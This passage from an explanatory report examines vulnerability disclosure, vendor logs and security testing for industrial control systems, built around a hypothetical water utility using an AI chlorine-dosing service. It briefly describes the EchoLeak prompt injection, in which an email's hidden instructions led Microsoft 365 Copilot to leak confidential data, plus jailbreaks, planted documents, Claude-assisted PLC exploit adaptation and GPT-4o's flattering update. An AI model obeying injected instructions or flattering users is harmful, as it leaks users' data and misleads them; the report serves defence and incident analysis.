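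### Delays and silent patches

In several cases, vendors and CISA published their advisories only after Wetzels and colleagues had made the flaws public. Small disagreements about the severity score or the wording of a mitigation delayed some advisories for months. One vendor delayed publication for months because it had no patch ready.

Delay is harder to defend when attackers already know about the flaw. In *Launched* (2026), the OT security company Dragos reports that it found actively exploited flaws during several incident investigations, told the vendors, and then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. Dragos doesn't give the number of cases or name the vendors, so this is evidence that such delays happen, but not of how common they are.

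A silent patch is a fix that the vendor releases without a CVE number. Forescout (2026) lists it among the bad practices that some industrial vendors still follow. In an office, a silent patch may do little harm because computers often install updates automatically. Plant staff have to test each update and wait for an outage, so they need a reason to install it. If the release notes for the gateway mention only "improved stability", the town utility may sensibly skip that version, but an attacker can compare the old and new software to find out what changed.

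Forescout credits the EU's Cyber Resilience Act with already pushing vendors towards coordinated disclosure, and mandatory reporting could shorten some of these delays.

### Advisories without a remedy

About a quarter of the 2025 advisories that Dragos reviewed contained neither a patch nor a mitigation from the vendor. The share is 26% in the press release by Dragos (2026) and 25% in the company's blog post. Its figures for wrong severity scores differ more, with 25% in the press release and 15% in slides that Dragos (2026) prepared for manufacturers.

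Dragos also reports that it supplied mitigations for 52% of advisories because the vendors hadn't. This larger group presumably includes advisories that offered a patch but no mitigation for plants that couldn't install it yet. The 52% is less reliable than the figure of a quarter with no remedy, because Dragos sells this kind of help and decided for itself when an advisory needed more.

Some remedies are out of reach for a small operator. According to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026), 45% of advisories in 2024 and 2025 recommended a hardware upgrade. Another 7.5% concerned end-of-life products that would never get a fix. For the town utility, a hardware upgrade means finding the money, running a tender and scheduling an outage, all while the flaw remains.

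Huff and colleagues looked for alternatives to patching in a different set of flaws, CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Eight analysts reviewed all 1,391 entries in the catalogue as of August 1, 2025. They found no vendor advisory for 11.3% of the flaws, usually because the product was no longer supported. For 70.4%, the advisory contained no workaround or mitigation. Another 5.0% came with advice too generic to apply, such as a list of best practices. Only 13.4% came with specific alternatives that a plant could use while it waited to patch.

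That 13.4% reflects ordinary software more than PLCs. Operating systems such as Windows account for a quarter of the catalogue, and the researchers classed only two entries as industrial control software. They estimate that 65.4% of the entries could plausibly be found in a plant, since control rooms also have browsers, firewalls and Windows machines. The estimate is rough because they used a language model to sort the products into categories. Dragos considers industrial advisories less complete than those from big office software vendors, so there is little reason to expect a better result for controllers.

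### Advisories that miss the operator

Plant operators sometimes don't hear about a flaw even when the vendor publishes it properly. Many operators rely on CISA's advisories, which covered 2,155 CVEs in 2025. Forescout found that only 22% of the flaws that vendors and other response teams published themselves in 2025 had a matching CISA advisory, down from 58% in 2024. The flaws without a matching advisory came from 134 vendors, and 61% of these flaws were of high or critical severity.

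EmberOT puts the 2025 share at 17.5%, down from 28.3% the year before. Both companies use data from the ICS Advisory Project, a volunteer-style tracking effort, but their 2024 figures are far apart, so they evidently count differently. They agree that CISA's coverage fell sharply and now leaves out most published flaws.

An operator can deal with this problem by following its vendors' own notices, but the work is tedious. Huff and colleagues found that 73.9% of the advisories in their study were ordinary web pages, and only 12.4% used the current standard format that software can read and compare with a list of equipment. Someone at the utility has to visit the pages and know what equipment the utility owns, which many organisations struggle to track.

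### Flaws in shared components

ProConOS is a runtime, the software inside a PLC that runs the plant's control program. Phoenix Contact supplies it, and many other manufacturers build it into their controllers. Flaws in its protocols received CVE numbers in 2014 and 2019, but the records mentioned only Phoenix Contact's own products. In 2016, one of these flaws received another CVE number for a Yokogawa controller, and nothing in that record linked it to the earlier one.

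Wetzels and colleagues eventually compiled a list of at-risk products from 12 other vendors, including ABB, Emerson and KUKA. They worked with Phoenix Contact, CISA and the German coordinator CERT@VDE to contact these companies. Until then, operators that owned the products were probably unaware of flaws that had been public for years.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) would have helped, but it wouldn't have been enough to determine which products were affected. Some manufacturers rename or modify the ProConOS runtime, and others use it without its protocols. Emerson's ControlWave controllers, for example, contain ProConOS but use Emerson's own protocol for engineering work, so not every ProConOS flaw affects them. An operator that finds ProConOS in an SBOM still needs the manufacturer to explain how the product uses it.

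Tracing can work when both the software supplier and the device maker cooperate. Silicon Labs published flaws in its wireless software, and Schneider Electric checked which of its products contained that software. In a January 2026 notice carried by CERT@VDE, Schneider Electric listed its heating controls and other devices as affected.

An AI model is also a shared component. If the model provider finds a weakness in the model behind the chlorine service, every equipment vendor that built on that model needs to know, and so do their customers. The provider may know its direct customers but is unlikely to know which of them run water plants.

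### What AI changes

There is less evidence about how AI companies handle reports of flaws, and it doesn't come from industrial sites. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for and analysed the disclosure policies of 264 general AI vendors drawn from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

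The share of vendors without a channel for reporting flaws varies widely by type of company. It was only 8% for model providers, compared with 68% for vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. If the same pattern holds in industry, a finder could probably report a flaw in the language model behind an operator assistant, but might have no way to report one in the platform behind a predictive maintenance tool. Large equipment vendors may do better than either group, because many already have teams that handle reports. EmberOT counts 282 advisories from Siemens in 2024 and 2025 and treats the number as a sign of a mature process, since a vendor with no CVEs may not be looking for vulnerabilities.

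A vendor with a reporting channel won't necessarily accept every report. Jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, were in scope at only three of the 11 vendors whose policies mentioned them. Hallucinations, in which a model produces false information, were in scope at one of seven. Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of unauthorised data access, which resembles traditional flaws.

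Bad advice from a model is difficult to handle as a vulnerability. The CVE record for ScadaBR identifies a product, an affected version and a known type of weakness. Suppose instead that, without any intrusion, the chlorine service's dosing model recommends 2.5 milligrams per litre when 1.0 would be enough. The utility may not know which version of the model it was using, and the provider may have replaced that version before anyone investigates. The same readings may produce a sensible dose on the next try. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining the model could alter its behaviour elsewhere.

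Vendors give similar reasons for excluding such problems. In the policies Piao and colleagues reviewed, Meta excludes results that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI refers to issues that "cannot be fixed directly". Seven vendors described some of the excluded behaviour as expected from a model. These are fair reasons for not paying a bounty to everyone who gets a chatbot to make a mistake, but they are less convincing when the model controls a pump.

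Another approach is to judge a flaw by its outcome, so that if an intruder can send a false reading that makes the model set too high a dose, the service has a vulnerability regardless of how the model works internally. One policy in the study accepts certain AI reports only when the model's output changes a victim's account or data. A setpoint that goes straight to a PLC would seem to meet such a test, but the same figure might not if it appears on a screen and an employee types it in.

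Judging by outcome still leaves out mistakes that involve no attacker. The AI Incident Database, from which Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents, collects public reports of AI failures and their harms. But it mostly records events after they have happened and doesn't identify which product versions operators should avoid. Even if an AI vendor disclosed signs of improper advice, as the December 2025 guidance calls for, AI has no equivalent of the CVE system for getting the warning to every affected plant.

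Some AI services also change faster than the disclosure process. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports tests of 414 internet-facing servers that connect language models to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Padilla found 68 flaws worth reporting but no standard channel for reporting them. At the time of writing, 19 of the flaws were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo. Of 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. These were general-purpose servers, many of them probably hobby projects, and a supplier to a water plant should be more stable. Still, a 90-day process is better suited to a controller that will be in service for 15 years than to a cloud connector that its developer may replace next week.

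### Withholding a flaw for security reasons

A vendor may withhold a vulnerability because it believes publication would help attackers. This concern has some merit in industrial plants. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* gives a median of 24 days in 2025 between a vulnerability's disclosure and the appearance of a public exploit, and an operator that patches only during planned outages may need much longer to patch. If the advisory also lacks a mitigation, publication could help attackers more than it helps the operator.

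Wetzels and colleagues reply that the flaw remains in the product whether or not the vendor announces it. Their reply is strongest when the operator can reduce the risk without a patch, such as by blocking a connection, because the vendor's silence delays that protection. It is also strong in the cases Dragos describes, where attackers were already using the flaw and only the defenders did not know about it.

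In a recent example of finders withholding details, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on December 5, 2026, that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

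The companies did publish a remedy. They urged everyone to move to NIST's post-quantum encryption standards, which rely on different mathematics and, they said, aren't affected by the weaknesses. This is a better model for an industrial vendor than silence. A vendor could tell customers to block a specific connection without explaining how to attack it, although a detailed mitigation may give attackers a hint about where to look.

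Even so, the remedy is less useful to a plant than to a software company. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. The town utility can't do that with a controller whose encryption comes from the manufacturer and may never change. It needs to know which of its connections are weak so that it can protect those first, but the announcement doesn't name the affected algorithms. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, while the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Both could be right if the danger is serious but not immediate, though an operator has no way to check.

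Governments may also want researchers to stop looking for vulnerabilities. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a government agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

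### Few flaws are ever exploited

Operators could reasonably question how much vendor disclosure matters. EmberOT counted 2,203 vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 with high or critical scores and found only 29 of them, or 1.32%, in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. If attackers ignore nearly all published flaws, a utility that misses a few advisories will usually come to no harm, and a small team that acts on every advisory will waste most of its time.

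The figure is a good reason not to treat all flaws as urgent, but a weaker reason not to disclose them, because operators can't identify the 29 that matter unless someone tells them what the flaws are and which products have them. The catalogue also lists flaws by CVE number, so it can't include one that a vendor fixed silently or never acknowledged.

The count is also likely to rise. Two ScadaBR flaws have CVE numbers from 2021, but CISA added them to the catalogue only in November and December 2025. The flaws that EmberOT counted have had much less time to attract attackers. Some attacks may also never be recognised. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of its assessments of industrial sites, and 30% of its incident cases began with operational problems that staff couldn't explain. Dragos's figure for active exploitation in 2025 is 4%, about three times EmberOT's.

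Attackers often don't need an unpatched flaw. Dream describes an attack on a decoy water plant in which a pro-Russian group logged in to ScadaBR with a default password. The group used one of the 2021 flaws to deface the operator's screen, changed setpoints, and turned off logs and alarms. For a plant that still uses a default password, changing it would do more good than a better supply of advisories.

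AI may make the less convenient flaws worth exploiting. In 2026, Forescout's researchers used Anthropic's Claude to adapt a working attack on one PLC model to another. Water utilities are among the users of these PLCs, according to Jones (2026) in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Paganini (2026), in *$536 and 8 Hours*, reports that the work took eight hours and cost $536. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that the attack succeeded, but that the researchers had to give Claude a lot of help and a later attempt to extend the attack destroyed the controller.

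The researchers concluded that, for now, the difficulty, cost and expertise required make this less attractive to attackers than easier methods. A criminal group could easily afford the $536, so the main barrier is the expert's time, which better models are likely to reduce. According to Forescout, the original advisory had already listed the second controller as vulnerable, so operators who read it had a warning, but the owners of the untraced ProConOS products did not.

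### Finding a mitigation without the vendor

Operators can often devise their own remedy for a flaw if they have a description of it. Huff and colleagues tested a method for doing this on flaws that attackers had exploited and that could affect plants. They matched public descriptions of each flaw, and of how attackers exploit it, to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods and the defences against each. They then turned the listed defences into steps that a plant could carry out and rated each by how much it should reduce the risk.

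The method produced 252 mitigations for 198 vulnerabilities. Network segmentation, which limits which systems can communicate with each other, was the most common. User training and limits on web content scored lower, mainly because most of the flaws don't depend on user action. Of the catalogue entries relevant to plants, 73.6% require none.

At the water plant, the advisory might state only that the gateway accepts setpoints without checking who sent them. Staff could classify this as an unauthorised command sent over the network. The obvious defence would be to restrict who can reach the gateway, using a firewall rule that accepts setpoint messages only from the control-room server. Staff should first test the rule on spare equipment, because blocking legitimate setpoints could do more harm than the flaw. Huff and colleagues recommend recording the reason for each measure, its expected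 effect, the risk of disruption and the test results.

These are early results. The researchers estimate that about 910 of the catalogue's 1,391 entries (65.4%) could be relevant to plants, so the 198 flaws cover a little over a fifth of them. The researchers themselves judged how effective the measures were, and they leave tests on representative equipment to future work. The study also took a team of analysts, which the town utility doesn't have. Huff and colleagues propose a shared public collection of mitigations, so that a small utility could adapt a rule that someone else has already tested.

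If a product has no maintainer, the operator can still reduce its exposure while planning a replacement. For ScadaBR, Dream recommends steps that don't require a response from the project: isolating the program from untrusted users, looking for accounts that administrators didn't create, and assuming intruders have already got in if the program was ever reachable from the internet.

The method doesn't work for a flaw that nobody has described publicly, and it has limited use for a flaw in a vendor's cloud service. The town utility can't add a firewall rule to the servers that run the dosing model. It can only restrict what the service sends into the plant, or disconnect the service until the vendor explains what went wrong.

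## The assumption that vendors will provide logs

An operator needs records to check a vendor's explanation of why its cloud service malfunctioned. When a pump burns out, most of the evidence is still at the plant, but some of the evidence about an AI service disappears within days unless someone saves it.

### Who holds which record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need after an incident with an AI agent (an AI system that acts through software tools). Much of it comes from a log of all inputs and outputs for each component, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the user's request, any retrieved documents, the model's written reasoning and the actions it took. Investigators also need the exact model version and a history of changes to it.

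The table combines these items with a plant's ordinary records and applies them to the chlorine service.

| Record | What it can settle | Who is likely to hold it | Can the operator keep its own copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor history | Whether the water or the analyser changed | Operator | Yes |
| Controller changes | Which value or rule in the PLC changed | Operator, if the equipment logs changes | Usually |
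| Network traffic | Which machine sent the command | Nobody, unless someone was recording | Yes, inside the plant |
| AI inputs and outputs | What the plant sent and what came back | Equipment vendor, model provider | Yes, where they enter and leave the plant |
| Model version | Whether the model had changed | Model provider, perhaps the equipment vendor | Only if each reply includes it |
| Instructions to the model | Whether the vendor told it to behave this way | Equipment vendor | No |
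| Documents retrieved | Whether it relied on wrong or planted text | Equipment vendor | Only those the operator supplied |
| Tool calls | What the AI looked up or changed | Equipment vendor | Only calls that reach the plant |
| Administrator access | Who could have altered the service | Cloud host, equipment vendor | No |

Some dosing models take in only numerical measurements and return a dose, with no written instructions, documents or tool calls. For these models, an investigator would ask for the model's settings and any calculations the vendor performs on the measurements before the model receives them.

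Network traffic is the easiest record to lose because a command crosses the plant in milliseconds and no device has to keep a copy. According to Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*, the evidence may be permanently lost if nobody was collecting it at the time.

### At 2:14 the setpoint rises

The control-room log shows the chlorine setpoint jumping to 2.5 at 2:10, but the server's clock is four minutes slow, so the change happened at 2:14. Nobody on the night shift ordered it. The cause could be an attack, an equipment failure, an AI error or a change that someone authorised without telling the shift, the four possibilities Dragos lists in its slides for manufacturers.

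Staff first check the historian, which shows that the analyser read about 1.0 all night. A sample taken at 2:20, before the extra chlorine reaches the outlet, matches that reading. The PLC's change log shows that only the setpoint changed, not the control rule. A recording of the plant network shows that the command came from the gateway that connects to the cloud service, not from a workstation or an engineer's laptop.

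The utility also records what passes through the gateway. A request with normal readings left at 2:14:02, so the plant didn't send the service bad data. A reply of 2.5 arrived six seconds later. But the equipment vendor's software may have added other material to the readings before passing them to the model, such as a dosing table for a different plant. An intruder on the vendor's server could also have sent the reply instead of the model.

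| Question | Where the answer is | Without the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Historian, PLC change log | Yes |
| Which machine sent it? | Network recording | Yes, as far back as the gateway |
| What was the AI shown? | Gateway record, vendor's full input to the model | Only the plant's part |
| Why did it answer 2.5? | Instructions, documents, reasoning, the model itself | No |
| Had the model been updated? | Model provider's change history | No, unless replies include a version number |

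The utility can try to reproduce the fault by sending the same request again and directing the reply to a spare PLC. If the service returns 2.5 every time, the utility has evidence to show the vendor. A reply of 1.0 is harder to interpret, because the provider may have replaced the model, the intruder may have left, or the model may return 2.5 only occasionally. If it did so in one of every 1,000 requests, 100 repeats would miss the fault about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A plant that requests a dose every five minutes sends 288 requests a day, so it would encounter the same fault about every three and a half days.

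Ezell and colleagues point out that properly reconstructing an incident requires the same model version and running conditions as when it happened. Only the companies behind the service can provide those.

### How often plants have their own records

The utility could answer two of the five questions fully because it was already recording before 2:14, which many plants would not have been. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) describes a May 2025 intrusion at a US utility in which attackers stole login details and used them to move through the network. Responders could not tell whether the attackers had headed for the control systems, because nobody had been collecting data on the neighbouring networks.

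Dragos has published its 46% figure on network monitoring with two opposite meanings. When it announced its 2026 annual review, Dragos said that 46% of assessments found adequate monitoring, but in its article on lessons from the field, it says that 46% of architecture reviews found substantial deficiencies. The second meaning is more likely to be correct, because a chart in the Dragos slides also labels the 46% as visibility gaps. The difference matters little in practice, since about half of the sites had a serious problem either way. These sites had hired Dragos, which sells monitoring software, and may not be typical.

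In 2025, 30% of Dragos's incident cases began with unexplained operational problems, the largest category, ahead of malware and ransomware at 23% each. These problems included inconsistent values and hardware failures that staff couldn't diagnose because nobody had yet collected the data. The 30% figure doesn't show how many cases turned out to be attacks. Dragos also found that 82% of operators had no clear criteria for when an odd event should prompt a security investigation. Without such criteria, a technician at the water plant might reset the dose at 2:30 and restart the gateway, erasing whatever it held in memory.

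The SANS survey of 696 practitioners, who weren't all customers of one company, had similar results. Only 13% claimed full visibility of every stage of an attack across their office and plant networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Help Net Security reports that plants caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. Detection platforms built for industrial networks found 38% of the incidents, more than any other method, but 43% of respondents named budget as the main obstacle to expanding them.

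### How logs go missing

Some equipment never generates logs. Older controllers had little spare computing power and slow connections, so they recorded little about themselves, as CISA and ASD's ACSC explain in *Secure by Demand*. Operators can also be mistaken about what they record. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes clients who spent three days searching for logs before finding they had never stored them. Wityak's cases involve employees who use AI tools without approval. The first evidence to disappear is usually the firewall's record of connections to AI platforms, which would be the main trace of a technician who pasted control settings into a public chatbot.

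Other vendors generate the log but charge extra for it. Microsoft did this with its cloud email until 2023. In June of that year, the US State Department discovered from a log of access to mailbox items that intruders were reading its messages. Microsoft included that log only in its more expensive licences, so customers on cheaper ones could not have found the intrusion the same way. In July, public criticism and discussions with CISA led Microsoft to announce that it would give standard customers more detailed logs at no extra cost and extend their default retention from 90 to 180 days. The change came too late to help customers who had needed the log that spring.

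A log in a closed format may be readable only with the vendor's software or by its staff. The utility could then have the record of 2:14 and still need to ask the vendor what it contains. If the vendor has closed down, the log may be unreadable.

Even a complete, readable log may not distinguish the AI from a person. If the dosing service signs in with the shift supervisor's account, the entry for 2:14 will show the supervisor's name. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI under a different identity from those of ordinary users and machines. An operator can often do this without the vendor's help by creating a separate account. A separate account doesn't solve the problem when an employee types in an assistant's advice, because the log will correctly show the employee's name but not the advice.

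### What current terms let customers keep

The vendor's cloud may hold the only full copy of an exchange, and published terms suggest that vendors don't keep it for long. AVEVA, an industrial software company, sells an Industrial AI Assistant that uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Under the assistant's terms, the language model keeps none of the customer data sent to it, and the customer is responsible for any action it takes based on the output. AVEVA's own software might still hold a history, but a customer that has to explain a bad decision can't expect Microsoft to have a copy.

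Siemens similarly divides the work on its Industrial Copilot. It supplies the automation part, while a GPT model on Azure processes the language, according to *Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot*. In *Azure OpenAI*, Microsoft support moderator Purilla (2025) explained that the service kept prompts and replies for 30 days to detect abuse, in Microsoft's environment rather than the customer's account. Microsoft stored neither for customers approved for modified monitoring. Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026) take precedence over its other supplemental terms for AI services, so they are the first place to look for a plant that wants a commitment on logs.

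Model providers use similar periods. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default. OpenAI says the business that builds on its programming interface, which at the water plant would be the equipment vendor, controls how long other data stored there is kept. OpenAI's compliance logs for enterprise customers also last 30 days, and customers who want them for longer have to download them continuously.

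Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't retain prompts and outputs by default, but that its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days' retention. Anthropic can keep content that its safety systems flag for up to two years. A trial feature lets customers export activity records to storage they choose, though the customer is again likely to be the equipment vendor. If the vendor reaches these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's platform, the cloud host holds the retained data, so the utility has one more company to ask.

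A thirty-day retention period is enough if the utility investigates the next morning and the equipment vendor forwards its request promptly. But if the service had crept from 1.0 to 1.3 and nobody noticed until a quarterly laboratory test found too many by-products, the earliest exchanges could be 90 days old, and the provider would have deleted them two months before. Even a six-month minimum could expire before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted in small steps, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns.

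Short retention also benefits the operator, since readings and dosing limits on someone else's server are useful to an attacker. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store full logs for a set period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and keep logs longer where an incident could be severe. A chlorine service seems to qualify for the longer period. A contract or a law can require longer retention, but an operator that keeps its own copy can let the vendor delete logs early and still investigate an incident.

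### What the operator can record itself

Passive network recording copies traffic from a switch without sending anything to the equipment, so it is unlikely to disturb an old controller. Software decodes the industrial protocols and lists each command, such as a write to the setpoint. According to Dragos' *The Vital Role of xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026), many organisations place their tools only at the border between the office and plant networks and miss activity inside the plant network. At the water plant, the recorder should sit between the gateway and the PLC. It can also store the raw traffic for replay, but a network that averages 10 megabits per second produces about 108 gigabytes a day. A small utility might therefore keep raw traffic for a week or two and the decoded commands for years.

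For the AI service itself, the operator can route every request and reply through its own gateway, which saves a copy before passing the message on. At 10 kilobytes per exchange, 288 exchanges a day take up about one gigabyte a year. If the operator built an assistant that calls a model directly, the gateway can record nearly everything the model received, including the system prompt, but if it bought the dosing service from an equipment vendor, the gateway records only the exchange with the vendor.

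Each record should contain the time, the sender's address, the account and an identifier that links a request to its reply, much as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend for OT logs in general. The operator should also ask the vendor to include the model version in every reply. Without the vendor's help, the operator can at least log the vendor's remote sessions into the plant, including who connected, from where, to which system, and what they did.

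The four-minute error in the control-room clock shows why all these devices need the same time. Uncorrected, the logs show the setpoint rising at 2:10 and the service replying at 2:14, which would rule out the reply as the cause. A time server inside the plant can keep most equipment's clocks synchronized. For a device that can't use one, staff can regularly record how far its clock has drifted.

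Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the records. One method is to compute a fingerprint, a short number that changes if even one character of the text changes, and to include each fingerprint in the next:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint and *H* the function that computes them. If someone alters the record for 2:14, every later fingerprint stops matching. An intruder who controls the log server could recompute them all, so the operator should store the latest fingerprint elsewhere each day, for example with its auditor. This reveals changes made after that point, but not records that were false when the server wrote them or events the server never recorded.

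The logs also need protection from curious people. A full record of an operator assistant includes whatever employees typed into it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that outsiders can sometimes identify people in data even after an organisation has removed the names.

### What the operator's copy leaves out

A recording at the plant's edge can't capture instructions that the equipment vendor adds in the cloud. EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, shows why such missing information matters. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues explain that the public advisories left out what an outsider would need to determine why the assistant complied. To judge the repair, they would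 want the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change history of Microsoft's defences. If a planted document caused the 2:14 reply, the utility would lack the same kinds of information.

Operators at the plant also can't see the vendor's own access. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic logs each time an employee reads a retained conversation, in a record that reviewers can't alter, and offers some organisations audit logs of this access. The town utility isn't Anthropic's customer, so it would have to get any such log from the equipment vendor. The log also wouldn't show who had signed in to the vendor's own servers.

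Text logs don't capture the calculations inside a model. A model's written reasoning can help explain an answer, but it doesn't always match what produced it. Even full access may not reveal why a model behaved as it did. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records, but could only tentatively explain that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together.

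Encryption can hide even the exchange at the plant's edge. A passive recorder on the cloud side of the vendor's gateway would capture the time, size and destination of each message but not its content. The operator's own gateway can decrypt the traffic only if the vendor's equipment accepts its certificate, and some devices accept only the manufacturer's. Recording on the plant side of the vendor's gateway often avoids the problem, because many older industrial protocols have no encryption. The utility would still see the readings going out and the setpoint coming in, but not anything the vendor's gateway adds in between.

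AI embedded in the controller is harder to observe, because the controller may process the reading, run the model and set the pump speed without sending a network request that the utility could record. The utility can compare the analyser's readings with the pump's speed and see that the dose was wrong, but unless the manufacturer built in a log, it may not be able to tell whether the model or the ordinary control rule set that dose.

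## The assumption that vendors will accept testing

Logs help an operator explain a bad dose after it has reached the water, but testing can reveal the fault earlier, on equipment that is not supplying customers. The December 2025 principles recommend testing, some of which an operator can do without the vendor. How much depends on what each test requires, from a spare device in the plant's workshop to the internal files of a model on someone else's servers.

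### Five kinds of test

| Test | Access it needs | What it can show | How a vendor can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test, at the factory and on site | The assembled system, usually with the vendor's staff | Whether the system does what the contract specifies | Keep the test list short; leave out the cloud service |
| Vulnerability scan | A network connection to the device | Known flaws, old software, open connections | Warranty or support conditions |
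| Firmware analysis | A copy of the software inside the device | Undocumented functions, built-in passwords, new flaws | Encryption, licence terms, a copyright claim |
| Adversarial test of a model | An account, or a separate test copy | How the model responds to false or hostile inputs | Terms of service, an account ban, no test copy |
| Inspection of weights or training data | The model's files and data records | What the model learned from, and some signs of tampering | Withhold the files |

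Vendors rarely object to acceptance tests, because payment often depends on them. At the water plant, an engineer would feed simulated chlorine readings into the system and check the pump's response, first in the integrator's workshop and again after installation. These tests are weak because they cover only an agreed list of checks. The list will include whether the dose rises when chlorine falls, but nobody thinks to include whether the pump still runs after another company has repaired it.

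A vulnerability scan sends messages to each device and compares the replies with a catalogue of known problems. CISA warns that older OT products are prone to crashing during noisy scans, so an operator should scan spare equipment or wait for an outage. CISA also suggests asking manufacturers, before purchase, how a product handles scans and whether it stays stable during them.

Firmware analysis doesn't require a running plant. Analysts copy the software stored in the device, convert it into a readable form, and trace what it does, and they can find functions that aren't in any manual.

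Adversarial tests of a hosted model are harder for the town utility to arrange because the equipment vendor holds the account with the model provider. If the provider mistook the tests for abuse and banned that account, the dosing service could stop at every plant the vendor serves.

Inspecting the model itself requires the most access. An engineer who can examine the training data might find, for example, that it includes no readings from water as cold as the plant's in January. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are much harder to interpret. Some providers publish them, so the vendor can't withhold them, but an engineer still can't check them line by line as they could a control rule.

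### What the law lets testers do

US copyright law forbids people to break the digital locks on software, even in a device they own. Since 2015, an exemption has allowed them to do so for good-faith security research. It covers devices that the researcher acquired lawfully, and other people's computers if the owner or operator agrees. The town utility could therefore examine the gateway in its own cabinet, but would need permission to examine the cloud host's server. The exemption doesn't protect against other claims, such as breach of a licence.

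In October 2024, the Library of Congress renewed the copyright exemption for security research and rejected a separate one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI. The Copyright Office had found that account bans and terms of service were the researchers' main obstacles, and that an exemption for bypassing digital locks would not remove them. These exemptions last three years, so both decisions apply until October 2027.

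Criminal law has become less of a threat to good-faith security researchers. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would stop charging them under the main federal hacking law, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* recounts. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs vulnerability reporting programmes, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

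In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had done so, according to a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) found that the leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, so researchers risked a ban or legal action.

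In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise by a company not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. The letter's organisers wanted protection from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a suspended researcher can't finish the work. In 2025, Shayne Longpre, one of the organisers, and colleagues proposed a fuller system for reporting AI flaws. It included a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than traditional security flaws, and a way to pass each report to every company the flaw affects. Sharing reports this way would suit the chlorine service, where the company that receives a report may not be the one that can fix the flaw.

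In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard safe harbour terms for AI. A company that adopts them promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party pursues claims against them. HackerOne's announcement didn't name any adopters. The terms cover only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If an equipment vendor adopted them, a utility could test the vendor's dosing add-on but would still lack the model provider's permission to attack the model behind it.

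The large model providers have kept more control over who tests their systems and how. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and commissions their work, which takes some of them five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy accepts good-faith research but requires testers to do no more than is needed to prove a vulnerability, and asks them to coordinate the timing of publication.

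An operator can learn much of what it wants to know without attacking the system. A utility that sends plausible readings to a service it pays for, and checks whether the resulting doses are safe, is using the service much as the vendor intended. The legal risk grows when the utility sends hostile inputs or reverse-engineers the software.

### The trains that stopped in other companies' workshops

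Two transport cases show how much outsiders can learn without the manufacturer's help. Neither concerned an AI component.

Lower Silesian Railways, in south-west Poland, runs 11 Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag and maintained by a different company, SPS. INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* reports that several trains developed faults that SPS couldn't explain. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", but the 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention one, according to RAILTARGET. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand zlotys a day, so it hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers.

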